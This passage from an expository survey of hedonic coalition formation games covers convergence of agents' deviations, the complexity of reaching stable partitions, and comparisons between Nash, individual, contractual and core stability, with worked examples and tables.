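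Starting with everyone in one coalition can also help when agents only like or dislike coalitions and members can veto newcomers. An agent then moves only to a coalition it likes, and it stays happy there because it can veto newcomers and its companions have no reason to leave. Each agent therefore moves at most once. In the earlier game where each agent likes only one pair, nobody moves if the agents start together, but they cycle if they start alone.

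Networks can also rule out cycles. *Individually Stable Dynamics in Coalition Formation over Graphs* studies which preferences and network shapes guarantee that agents eventually stop moving when a coalition's members can veto newcomers. On a star, they stop if everyone likes company at least as much as being alone. The outer agents never leave the center, since they could only go off alone. The center leaves only for something better and can veto newcomers, so it never ends up worse off and can move only finitely many times.

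### Reaching a stable partition can be harder than finding one

In a fractional hedonic game, an agent's utility is the sum of its values for the other members of its coalition, divided by the coalition's size. If no values are negative, putting all agents in one coalition is stable, so finding a stable partition is trivial. Yet Brandt, Bullinger and Wilczynski proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether agents who start alone can reach a stable partition through moves with an entry veto, even if the values are symmetric. This problem might not be in NP, because the natural proof of a "yes" answer is a sequence of moves, which could be exponentially long.

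Deciding whether every sequence of moves ends is also hard. The problem is coNP-hard for several kinds of games, including anonymous games without ties. This means it is at least as hard as every problem whose "no" answers have proofs that a computer can check quickly.

Fractional games are easier when all values are symmetric and either 0 or 1. Agents who start alone then form only groups of mutual friends, and each move raises the number of pairs of friends who are together, so the process ends after at most n(n − 1)/2 moves. Each agent would move at most once if the agents always formed the largest possible group of mutual friends first, but finding that group is NP-hard.

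Researchers usually proved such results one game class and one consent rule at a time. Zech and Bullinger proved general theorems that need only a single badly behaved game as input. They cover additive and fractional games, as well as modified fractional games, in which agents judge a coalition by the average value of its other members. For any of these classes:

- If there is one game and starting partition from which the agents can never reach a stable partition, deciding possible convergence is NP-hard.
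- If there is one in which the agents can cycle, but in which every sequence ends once a certain lone agent is removed, deciding necessary convergence is coNP-hard.

A single game without a stable partition is enough for both results.

The theorems apply to any rule that allows every move nobody objects to and only Nash deviations, provided that whether it allows a move depends only on how the move changes the utilities of the agents involved. The rule must also allow any move that is better for those agents than one it already allows.

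The proof uses exact cover by 3-sets to control whether an agent, γ, is free to join another game. At first γ is in a group with β, who would rather be with a third agent, α. But α's group also contains agents who represent sets, and β dislikes them. A set's agent can leave only to join a group that contains exactly the agents for its three elements, and there are only as many such groups as there are sets in an exact cover. So β joins α, leaving γ alone, only if an exact cover exists. For possible convergence, γ then joins the badly behaved game and stops a cycle that would otherwise never end. For necessary convergence, γ starts a cycle in a game that would otherwise converge.

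Zech and Bullinger also found suitable games for every voting rule in which a move needs approval from some fixed share of each coalition's non-indifferent members. Both problems are therefore hard in all three classes, even if each coalition requires 99% approval. The exception is when both shares are 100%, in which case every sequence ends. This doesn't contradict the results for friends and enemies, because those games allow only certain values.

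### Sequences that end, but not soon

In symmetric additive games, every sequence of moves ends, but the earlier bound on its length is exponential if the weights are exponentially large. Brandt, Bullinger and Tappe adapted an example from another optimization problem to show that agents can actually make exponentially many moves.

The construction is a chain of three agents followed by k blocks of five. The weights roughly halve from each block to the next. At certain points, an agent gives up two links in its own block for one link to the previous block that weighs slightly more than both combined. In the last block, for instance, it gives up links of weight 8 and 6 for one of weight 15. It gains only 1, but its departure allows the other agents in its block to make further improving moves.

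As a result, one agent in each block moves twice as often as its counterpart in the previous block. The one at the start of the chain moves twice, and the one in block k moves 2ᵏ⁺¹ times. With 20 blocks and 103 agents, the one in the last block moves about 2.1 million times. With 50 blocks and 253 agents, it moves about 2 × 10¹⁵ times.

No weight in this example is negative, so no agent would veto a newcomer, and a single coalition of all the agents would be stable. The long sequence is possible because the agents start in two coalitions and move in an unfavorable order.

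Even with vetoes on both entry and exit, sequences of moves can be exponentially long in additive games. Zech and Bullinger found that if everyone starts alone, there is always a short sequence that reaches the same final partition. Each coalition in that partition contains exactly one agent who never moved, and the others can join that agent directly, in the order of their last moves in the original sequence. If 50 agents end up in ten coalitions, 40 moves are enough.

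Finding this shortcut requires knowing the final partition, so Zech and Bullinger looked for games in which an algorithm can find a short sequence without that knowledge. If s agents assign a positive value to somebody who assigns them 0, their algorithm finds a sequence of at most sˢ + n moves. For 50 agents, that is 77 moves if s = 3, but just over 10 billion if s = 10. The resulting partition is also individually rational, because no agent ever becomes worse off than it was alone. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm can always find such a partition is an open question.

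It is also hard to tell how quickly agents could finish. Boehmer, Bullinger and Kerkmann (2022) proved in *Causes of Stability in Dynamic Coalition Formation* that, when agents in an additive game start alone, it is NP-hard to decide whether they can reach a Nash-stable partition within a given number of moves. The same holds with an entry or exit veto.

### When moves change preferences

All these results assume that agents' preferences stay the same however often others join or leave them. In the two-agent pursuit, agent 2 would probably lose patience eventually, or agent 1 would start to appreciate the attention. Boehmer and colleagues model both reactions in additive and modified fractional games. A resentful agent lowers its value for another agent by 1 each time that agent leaves it, and an appreciative agent raises its value for another by 1 each time that agent joins it.

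Suppose agent 2 values agent 1 at 1, agent 1 values agent 2 at −1, and they start together. If agent 2 is resentful, its value for agent 1 falls to 0 when agent 1 leaves, so agent 2 does not follow. If agent 1 is appreciative instead, its value for agent 2 rises to 0 when agent 2 rejoins it, so agent 1 no longer wants to leave. But if agents resent those they leave, agent 1 keeps leaving and agent 2 keeps following, because agent 1's value for agent 2 falls further each time.

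For additive games, Boehmer and colleagues established the following:

| Agents' reaction | Nash deviations | With an entry veto | With an exit veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resentful | Open | Always end | Open |
| Resentful, and never join a coalition worse than being alone | Always end | Always end | Always end |
| Appreciative | Open | Open | Always end |

The result in the second row depends on resentment building up. If agent j keeps leaving agent i, agent i's value for j eventually falls so low that i won't join any coalition containing j. Without this restriction, an agent might still join a coalition it hates to escape an even worse one.

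The open questions in the table are closely linked because running a repeating cycle backward turns every departure into an arrival. Adjusting the initial values can therefore turn a cycle of resentful agents into a cycle of appreciative ones, and vice versa. In modified fractional games, Nash deviations can cycle under either reaction. The example for resentful agents has six agents and repeats every 18 moves, with each agent leaving every other agent exactly once per cycle. All values therefore fall at the same rate, and the agents' preferences between the relevant coalitions don't change.

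Boehmer and colleagues also simulated additive games in which 50 agents start alone and make random Nash deviations. In one set of 100 games, all values were random whole numbers between −100 and 100. In another, each agent had a general popularity in this range, and the others' values for it differed only slightly. With fixed values, the moves ended within 100,000 steps in no games in the first set and three in the second. With resentful or appreciative agents, the moves ended in every game in both sets.

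| Values | Reaction | Average number of moves | Average size of the largest coalition | Agents who would still move under their original values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Resentful | 60,055 | 1 | 50 |
| Random | Appreciative | 4,309 | 42.6 | 22.2 |
| Random | Both | 15,261 | 18.4 | 10.2 |
| Based on popularity | Resentful | 968 | 25.2 | 5.1 |
| Based on popularity | Appreciative | 1,226 | 25.2 | 5.1 |
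| Based on popularity | Both | 694 | 25.3 | 4.7 |

With random values, resentful agents stop moving only because they now dislike everybody, and they all end up alone. Every one of them would want to move under their original values. When values depend on popularity, the agents settle long before their preferences have changed much, and only about one in ten would want to move under the original values.

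In a smaller test with 25 agents and values based on popularity, the moves ended in 13 of 100 games even when values stayed fixed, taking about 100 steps on average in those games. In all 13, resentful agents also reached partitions that were Nash stable under their original values.

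## How does Nash stability compare with other kinds of stability?

Under Nash stability, one agent at a time can move wherever it likes. Other kinds of stability require the affected agents to consent, or also allow groups to move together.

### Who may move, and who must agree

*Hedonic coalition formation games* (Karakaya, 2011) classifies moves by whether agents need approval to leave a coalition and to enter one. Members withhold approval only if the move would make them worse off.

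| | Free entry | Entry needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| Free exit | Nash stability (EU citizens moving between member countries) | Individual stability (people changing clubs) |
| Exit needs approval | Contractual Nash stability (volunteers joining an army) | Contractual individual stability (members of a criminal organization) |

Several other notions consider groups or whole partitions:

- A partition is core stable if no group could form a coalition of its own in which every member is better off.
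- It is strictly core stable if no group could form a coalition in which some member is better off and none is worse off.
- It is strongly Nash stable if no set of agents could all gain by moving at the same time, whether they form new coalitions, join existing ones or trade places.
- It is Pareto optimal if no other partition is better for somebody and worse for nobody.

The arrows below mean that every partition with the first property also has the second:

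- strong Nash → Nash → individual → contractual individual
- Nash → contractual Nash → contractual individual
- strong Nash → core
- strict core → core
- strict core → individual
- strict core → Pareto optimal → contractual individual

Aziz and Brandl prove several of these implications. In a strict core stable partition, no group can form a new coalition in which somebody gains and nobody loses. The partition is therefore individually stable, because an agent who gained by joining a coalition without hurting its members would create such a group. It is also Pareto optimal, because in any Pareto improvement, the new coalition of an agent who gained would be such a group. A Pareto-optimal partition is contractually individually stable because a move that benefits the agent and hurts nobody in either coalition is a Pareto improvement.

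Four partitions show why no further implications hold between the main notions. In the two-agent pursuit, agent 1 wants to be alone and agent 2 wants to be with agent 1. In the trio game, each of the three agents most prefers being all together, then being alone, then being in a pair. In the last example, from *On Hedonic Games with Common Ranking Property* (Caskurlu and Kizilkaya, 2022), agent 1 is indifferent to company and agent 2 wants to join agent 1.

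| Partition | Nash | Individual | Contractual Nash | Core | Pareto optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit, apart | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pursuit, together | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trio, all alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Indifferent agent 1, apart | No | No | No | Yes | No |

So neither Nash stability nor core stability implies the other. In the trio, no agent gains by joining just one other, but all three would gain by forming one coalition. In the pursuit, agent 2 wants to join agent 1, but the two can't form a pair that both prefer.

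A game may also have one kind of stable partition and lack the other. The pursuit has a core-stable partition but no Nash-stable one. For the reverse, take the earlier ring of three agents and let them prefer being all together to being alone:

- agent 1: {1, 2} ≻ {1, 3} ≻ {1, 2, 3} ≻ {1}
- agent 2: {2, 3} ≻ {1, 2} ≻ {1, 2, 3} ≻ {2}
- agent 3: {1, 3} ≻ {2, 3} ≻ {1, 2, 3} ≻ {3}

The partition with everyone together is Nash stable, because nobody wants to be alone. But no partition is core stable, because any two agents would both gain by leaving the full group as a pair, and once a pair exists, one of its members and the agent left out would both gain by pairing up.

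Symmetric additive games can behave in the same way, although they always have a Nash-stable partition. Aziz, Brandt and Seedig give an example with six agents:

- w(1, 2) = w(3, 4) = w(5, 6) = 6
- w(2, 3) = w(4, 5) = w(1, 6) = 5
- w(1, 3) = w(3, 5) = w(1, 5) = 4
- all other weights are −33

The partition {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5}, {6} is Nash stable. However, agents 1, 5 and 6 could raise their utilities from 6, 9 and 0 to 9, 10 and 11 by forming a coalition. The result, {3, 4}, {1, 5, 6}, {2}, is the original partition with every agent's number shifted by two, so another group of three would gain by breaking away. No partition of this game is core stable. Aziz, Brandt and Seedig proved that deciding whether a symmetric additive game has a core-stable partition is NP-hard.

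### Agents who trade places

A partition can be both Nash stable and core stable and still not be strongly Nash stable. Aziz and Brandl show this with four agents in a ring, who would rather be alone than in any coalition not listed:

- agent 1: {1, 2} ≻ {1, 4} ≻ {1}
- agent 2: {2, 3} ≻ {1, 2} ≻ {2}
- agent 3: {3, 4} ≻ {2, 3} ≻ {3}
- agent 4: {1, 4} ≻ {3, 4} ≻ {4}

No partition of this game is strongly Nash stable. In {1, 2}, {3, 4}, agent 2 would like to be with agent 3, but joining the other pair would make a group of three. Agents 2 and 3 won't leave together either, because agent 3 prefers agent 4. But agents 2 and 4 both gain if they trade places, which gives {1, 4}, {2, 3}. Agents 1 and 3 would then both gain by trading places, which restores the original partition.

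Strong Nash stability doesn't guarantee Pareto optimality, because a group's move blocks a partition only if every agent who moves strictly gains. A trade that helps one agent and leaves the other indifferent therefore doesn't block it. Strict strong Nash stability, which top responsiveness and mutuality guarantee, also rules out these trades.

Karakaya also showed that strongly Nash-stable partitions exist under the descending separable preferences that Burani and Zwicker introduced. In the simplest case, each agent i has a weight w(i), and any two agents i and j value each other at w(i) + w(j). A stable partition has one coalition that starts with the highest-weight agent and adds the others in descending order until the next one would rather be alone. That agent and all those after it stay alone.

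If the weights are 5, 3, 1, −2 and −4, the second and third agents join the first. The fourth would get 3 + 1 − 1 = 3 from joining these three, so it does. The fifth would get 1 − 1 − 3 − 6 = −9, so it stays alone. The third agent would prefer a coalition without the fourth, but the first two like having the fourth there and wouldn't leave with the third.

Karakaya's results place core stability closer to individual stability than to Nash stability. If agents have no ties in their rankings, and groups need approval to enter coalitions but not to leave them, a partition withstands all joint moves exactly when it is core-stable.

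### Stability that is always achievable

Every hedonic game has a contractually individually stable partition because, as the previous section explained, moves that hurt nobody can't go on forever. *On Myopic Stability Concepts for Hedonic Games* (Sung and Dimitrov, 2007) proved that a stable partition still exists if groups may also break away when this hurts nobody. Any Pareto-optimal partition is stable in this sense.

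The number of moves depends on how many levels of satisfaction an agent can distinguish. Nobody ever drops to a lower level, so an agent with L levels can move at most L − 1 times. When agents rank one another and judge a coalition by its worst member, Aziz and colleagues therefore get a limit of n(n − 1) moves in total, or 2,450 for 50 agents. When agents judge a coalition by its best member and break ties by size, the limit is n²(n − 1), or 122,500. If everyone starts alone, the final partition is also individually rational.

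An agent in an additive game can have exponentially many levels, and sequences of permitted moves can be exponentially long. Aziz, Brandt and Seedig avoid these sequences by building the coalitions directly. Say that an agent tolerates another if it assigns it a value of at least 0, and likes it if the value is positive. With the correction from *Single-Deviation Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games with Constrained Coalition Sizes*, the algorithm works roughly as follows:

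1. Pick any agent who doesn't yet have a coalition. It can start a new coalition or join an existing one whose members all tolerate it.
2. For each option, the agent adds up its values for the current members and for the friends it could bring. These are the remaining agents whom it likes and whom all current members tolerate.
3. It takes the best option and brings those friends along.
4. Other remaining agents join the same coalition if all its members tolerate them and at least one likes them.
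5. Repeat until every agent has a coalition.

Agents who were brought along or who joined in step 4 can't leave, because somebody in their coalition likes them and would object. The agent picked in step 1 may be free to leave but has no reason to. Its own coalition never gets worse for it, because agents can join later only if it tolerates them. Any other coalition open to it can gain only agents that it already counted in step 2.

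In the earlier example, which showed the flaw in the original version, agent 3 now values joining agent 2 together with agent 4 at 2 + 2 = 4, so it prefers that to the 3 it would get with agent 1.

Contractual individual stability can trap agents in coalitions they want to leave. If the algorithm picks agent 2 first in the pursuit game, agent 2 brings agent 1 along, and agent 1 can't leave. If it picks agent 1 first, both end up alone. Both partitions are contractually individually stable, but agent 1 would accept only the second.

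### When all members receive the same value

In a common-value game, every member of a coalition S receives the same value U(S). For example, partners in a firm may divide its profits equally, and students who work on a project together may receive the same grade.

This guarantees a core-stable partition but not a Nash-stable one. Caskurlu and Kizilkaya give an example with two agents: U({1}) = 1, U({1, 2}) = 2 and U({2}) = 3. Agent 1 wants to be with agent 2, who wants to be alone, so this is another pursuit, and neither partition is Nash-stable.

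To find a partition that is both core stable and individually stable, Caskurlu and Kizilkaya use a greedy algorithm:

1. Form the coalition with the highest value. If several are tied, choose one with the most members.
2. Remove its members and every coalition that contains any of them.
3. Repeat with the remaining agents.

The members of the first coalition can't do better anywhere, so they won't join a breakaway group. They also refuse any newcomer, because the larger coalition would be worth less. The same reasoning applies to each later coalition in turn. The algorithm takes polynomial time in the length of the list of acceptable coalitions, which may be exponential in the number of agents.

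Caskurlu and Eser (2025), in *(Submodular) Hedonic Games with Common Ranking Property*, proved that a greedy algorithm can find a partition that also withstands joint moves in which every mover gains and nobody in the coalitions they join loses. The rule above also produces such a partition. Suppose agents made such a move, and let T be the most valuable coalition that now contains a mover. Let C be the earliest-formed original coalition that shares a member with T.

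- When C formed, all members of T were available, so C is worth at least as much as T. The shared member didn't lose, so the two are worth the same.
- A member of C who moved would now be in a coalition worth more than T, which is impossible. So nobody in C moved, and T contains all of C plus at least one mover.
- T is then as valuable as C and larger, so the rule would have chosen T or another coalition of at least that size instead of C.

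Even in these games, agents may have to choose between the two kinds of veto. In Caskurlu and Eser's example, three agents have the values U({1, 2}) = 3, U({1}) = U({2}) = 2, U({1, 3}) = U({1, 2, 3}) = 1 and U({3}) = U({2, 3}) = 0.

| Partition | Values for agents 1, 2, 3 | Individually stable? | Contractually Nash stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3} | 2, 2, 0 | No, agent 1 joins agent 2 | No, agent 1 joins agent 2 |
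| {1, 2}, {3} | 3, 3, 0 | Yes, the pair refuses agent 3 | No, agent 3 joins the pair |
| {1, 3}, {2} | 1, 2, 1 | No, agent 1 leaves | Yes, agent 3 stops agent 1 from leaving |
| {2, 3}, {1} | 2, 0, 0 | No, agent 2 leaves | No, agent 2 leaves and agent 3 still has 0 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1, 1, 1 | No, agent 1 leaves | No, agent 2 leaves and the others still have 1 |

The only individually stable partition is not contractually Nash stable, because agent 3 can join the pair without leaving anyone behind to veto its exit. An exit veto does let agent 3 keep agent 1 in a coalition that gives agent 1 half of what it would get alone.

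Nash stability is guaranteed if an additional member never lowers a coalition's value. Nobody then objects to a newcomer, so individual stability and Nash stability are the same. In *Hedonic Expertise Games*, Caskurlu, Kizilkaya and Ozen (2020) study teams in which members' skills complement each other and each extra member adds less than the one before, and prove that there is always a partition that is Nash stable, core stable and Pareto optimal. Teams have a maximum size, since otherwise everyone would join one team.

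In common-value games, the total payoff can be much lower in a stable partition than in the best one. Suppose 50 agents would each get 1 if they all worked together, agent 1 would get 1.01 alone, and every other coalition is worth 0. Agent 1 works alone in every core-stable partition, so the total is 1.01 instead of 50. Caskurlu and Kizilkaya proved that with n agents, every core-stable partition achieves at least 1/n of the highest possible total, and this example comes close to that limit.

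### Are stable partitions rare?

Counterexamples show that a stable partition may not exist, but they don't show how often this happens. *Stability in Random Hedonic Games* (Bullinger and Kraiczy, 2024) studies additive games in which each agent's value for each other agent is an independent random number between −1 and 1. It proves that the probability that a Nash-stable partition exists approaches zero as the number of agents grows.

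The proof estimates the expected number of stable partitions. In a Nash-stable partition with k coalitions, each agent must like its own coalition at least as much as each of the other k − 1. With random values, all n agents do so with probability at most (1/k)ⁿ. There are at most kⁿ/k! partitions into k coalitions, so the expected number of stable ones is at most 1/k!, which is tiny if k is large.

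If k is small, being alone matters more, because an agent dislikes all k coalitions with probability about 1/2ᵏ and would then rather be alone. For partitions without lone agents, this lowers the bound to (1 − 1/2ᵏ)ⁿ/k!. Bullinger and Kraiczy use a similar bound for partitions with lone agents. For 50 agents, the bounds for all partitions add up to less than 2%. This fits the earlier simulations with fixed random values, in which no game reached a stable partition.

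The result depends on likes and dislikes being balanced. If values are positive on average, each agent's likes outweigh its dislikes once there are enough agents, so the probability that the partition with everyone together is Nash stable approaches one as the number of agents grows. This may take many agents. If values lie between −0.8 and 1, the probability that nobody wants to leave is only about 1% for 50 agents but almost 100% for 1,000.

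Contractual Nash stability is much easier to achieve. Even with balanced values, each of 50 agents is almost certain to be liked by at least one of the other 49, who can stop it from leaving. A single coalition of all 50 is then contractually Nash stable, although about half of the agents would rather be alone.

Bullinger and Kraiczy therefore looked for partitions that are both individually stable and contractually Nash stable. Their algorithm has three stages:

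1. Divide the agents into 20 sets of nearly equal size. Within each set, form small groups of agents who all value one another at ½ or more.
2. Merge one group from each set into a larger coalition, as long as no agent's dislike of the other groups is too strong.
3. Add each leftover agent to a different coalition in which it has positive utility.

The first stage ensures that agents like their own coalitions and that someone there would object if they left. The merging makes the coalitions large enough to keep outsiders out. Each group has about ½ log₁₆ n members, so a merged coalition contains 19 groups from sets other than a given outsider's. The probability that none of their members objects to the outsider is at most

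(1/2)^(19 × ½ log₁₆ n) = n^(−19/8).

There are at most n² outsider-coalition pairs, so the probability that some outsider can enter some coalition is at most n^(−3/8), which approaches zero as n grows.

The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but its guarantee is for extremely large games. The proof's bound on failed mergers becomes useful only when the small groups have well over 10,000 members, and group size grows so slowly with the number of agents that this would require more than 16^20,000 agents. It is still unknown how often such partitions exist in games of realistic size and how to find them.

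### Results for different kinds of preferences

The table compares Nash, individual and core stability. "Always" means that a stable partition is guaranteed to exist, and the text after it states how hard it is to find one. "NP-complete" and "Σ₂ᵖ-complete" mean that a stable partition may not exist, and give the complexity of deciding whether one does.

| Preferences | Nash | Individual | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
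| Listed coalitions | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Group size only | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Liked coalitions given by formulas | NP-complete | Always, polynomial | Always, hard |
| Activities, decreasing preferences | Always, polynomial | Always, polynomial | Always, polynomial |
| Appreciation of friends | NP-complete | Always, polynomial | Always, polynomial |
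| Top responsiveness and mutuality | Always, polynomial | Always, polynomial | Always, polynomial |
| Aversion to enemies | NP-complete | Always, polynomial | Always, NP-hard |
| Aversion to enemies, mutual friendship | Always, polynomial | Always, polynomial | Always, NP-hard |
| Best member, no ties | May not exist, polynomial to decide | Always, polynomial | Always, polynomial |
| Marriage games | NP-complete | Always, polynomial | Always, polynomial |
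| Additive | NP-complete | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Additive, symmetric | Always, PLS-complete | Always, PLS-complete | May not exist, NP-hard to decide |
| Fractional | NP-complete | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Common values, listed coalitions | May not exist | Always, polynomial | Always, polynomial |

Letting a group's members veto newcomers also makes a stable partition easy to find in three other kinds of games where a Nash-stable one may not exist: games with single-peaked preferences over group size, games with two colors of agents, and games on acyclic networks.

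In the activity games, core stability follows from Nash stability if a group may take over an activity only when the group includes everyone already doing it. Those agents can't gain from a takeover, because the activity would be at least as crowded as before. So the group would have to choose an unused activity. But each member would like that activity at least as much alone, so any of them could gain by moving there alone, and the original partition wouldn't be Nash stable.

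*Complexity of Strong Popularity in Hedonic Games* (Gilboa, 2026) notes that problems about single-agent moves are often NP-complete, while those about group moves are often Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Gilboa studies strong popularity, which requires a partition to beat every other partition in a majority vote. In additive games without negative values, such a partition exists exactly when chains of positive values connect all the agents. That partition puts all the agents in one coalition and is also Nash stable.

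### When is Nash stability the right requirement?

Nash stability suits situations in which agents don't coordinate and can move freely, such as choosing a public beach, where nobody has to ask permission. Karakaya describes it using an ordinary game in which each agent chooses a label, and agents with the same label form a coalition. If there are more labels than agents, the Nash-stable partitions correspond exactly to the Nash equilibria of this game.

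Nash stability is also a cautious choice when an organizer doesn't know who will be able to block moves. A Nash-stable partition remains stable whatever vetoes the agents have, whereas an individually stable one may become unstable if members can't keep newcomers out.

Nash stability is too strict when entry barriers exist. A research team can turn down an applicant, so the applicant's wish to join need not make a partition unstable. Requiring Nash stability would rule out many workable partitions, and almost always all of them in large random games with balanced values. Bullinger and Kraiczy see this as an argument against the concept.

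Nash stability is too weak if agents can easily talk to each other. In a Nash-stable partition, two students in different full rooms may both want to swap places, and three people who work alone may all want to start a firm together. Core stability rules out the second case, but only strong Nash stability also rules out the first.
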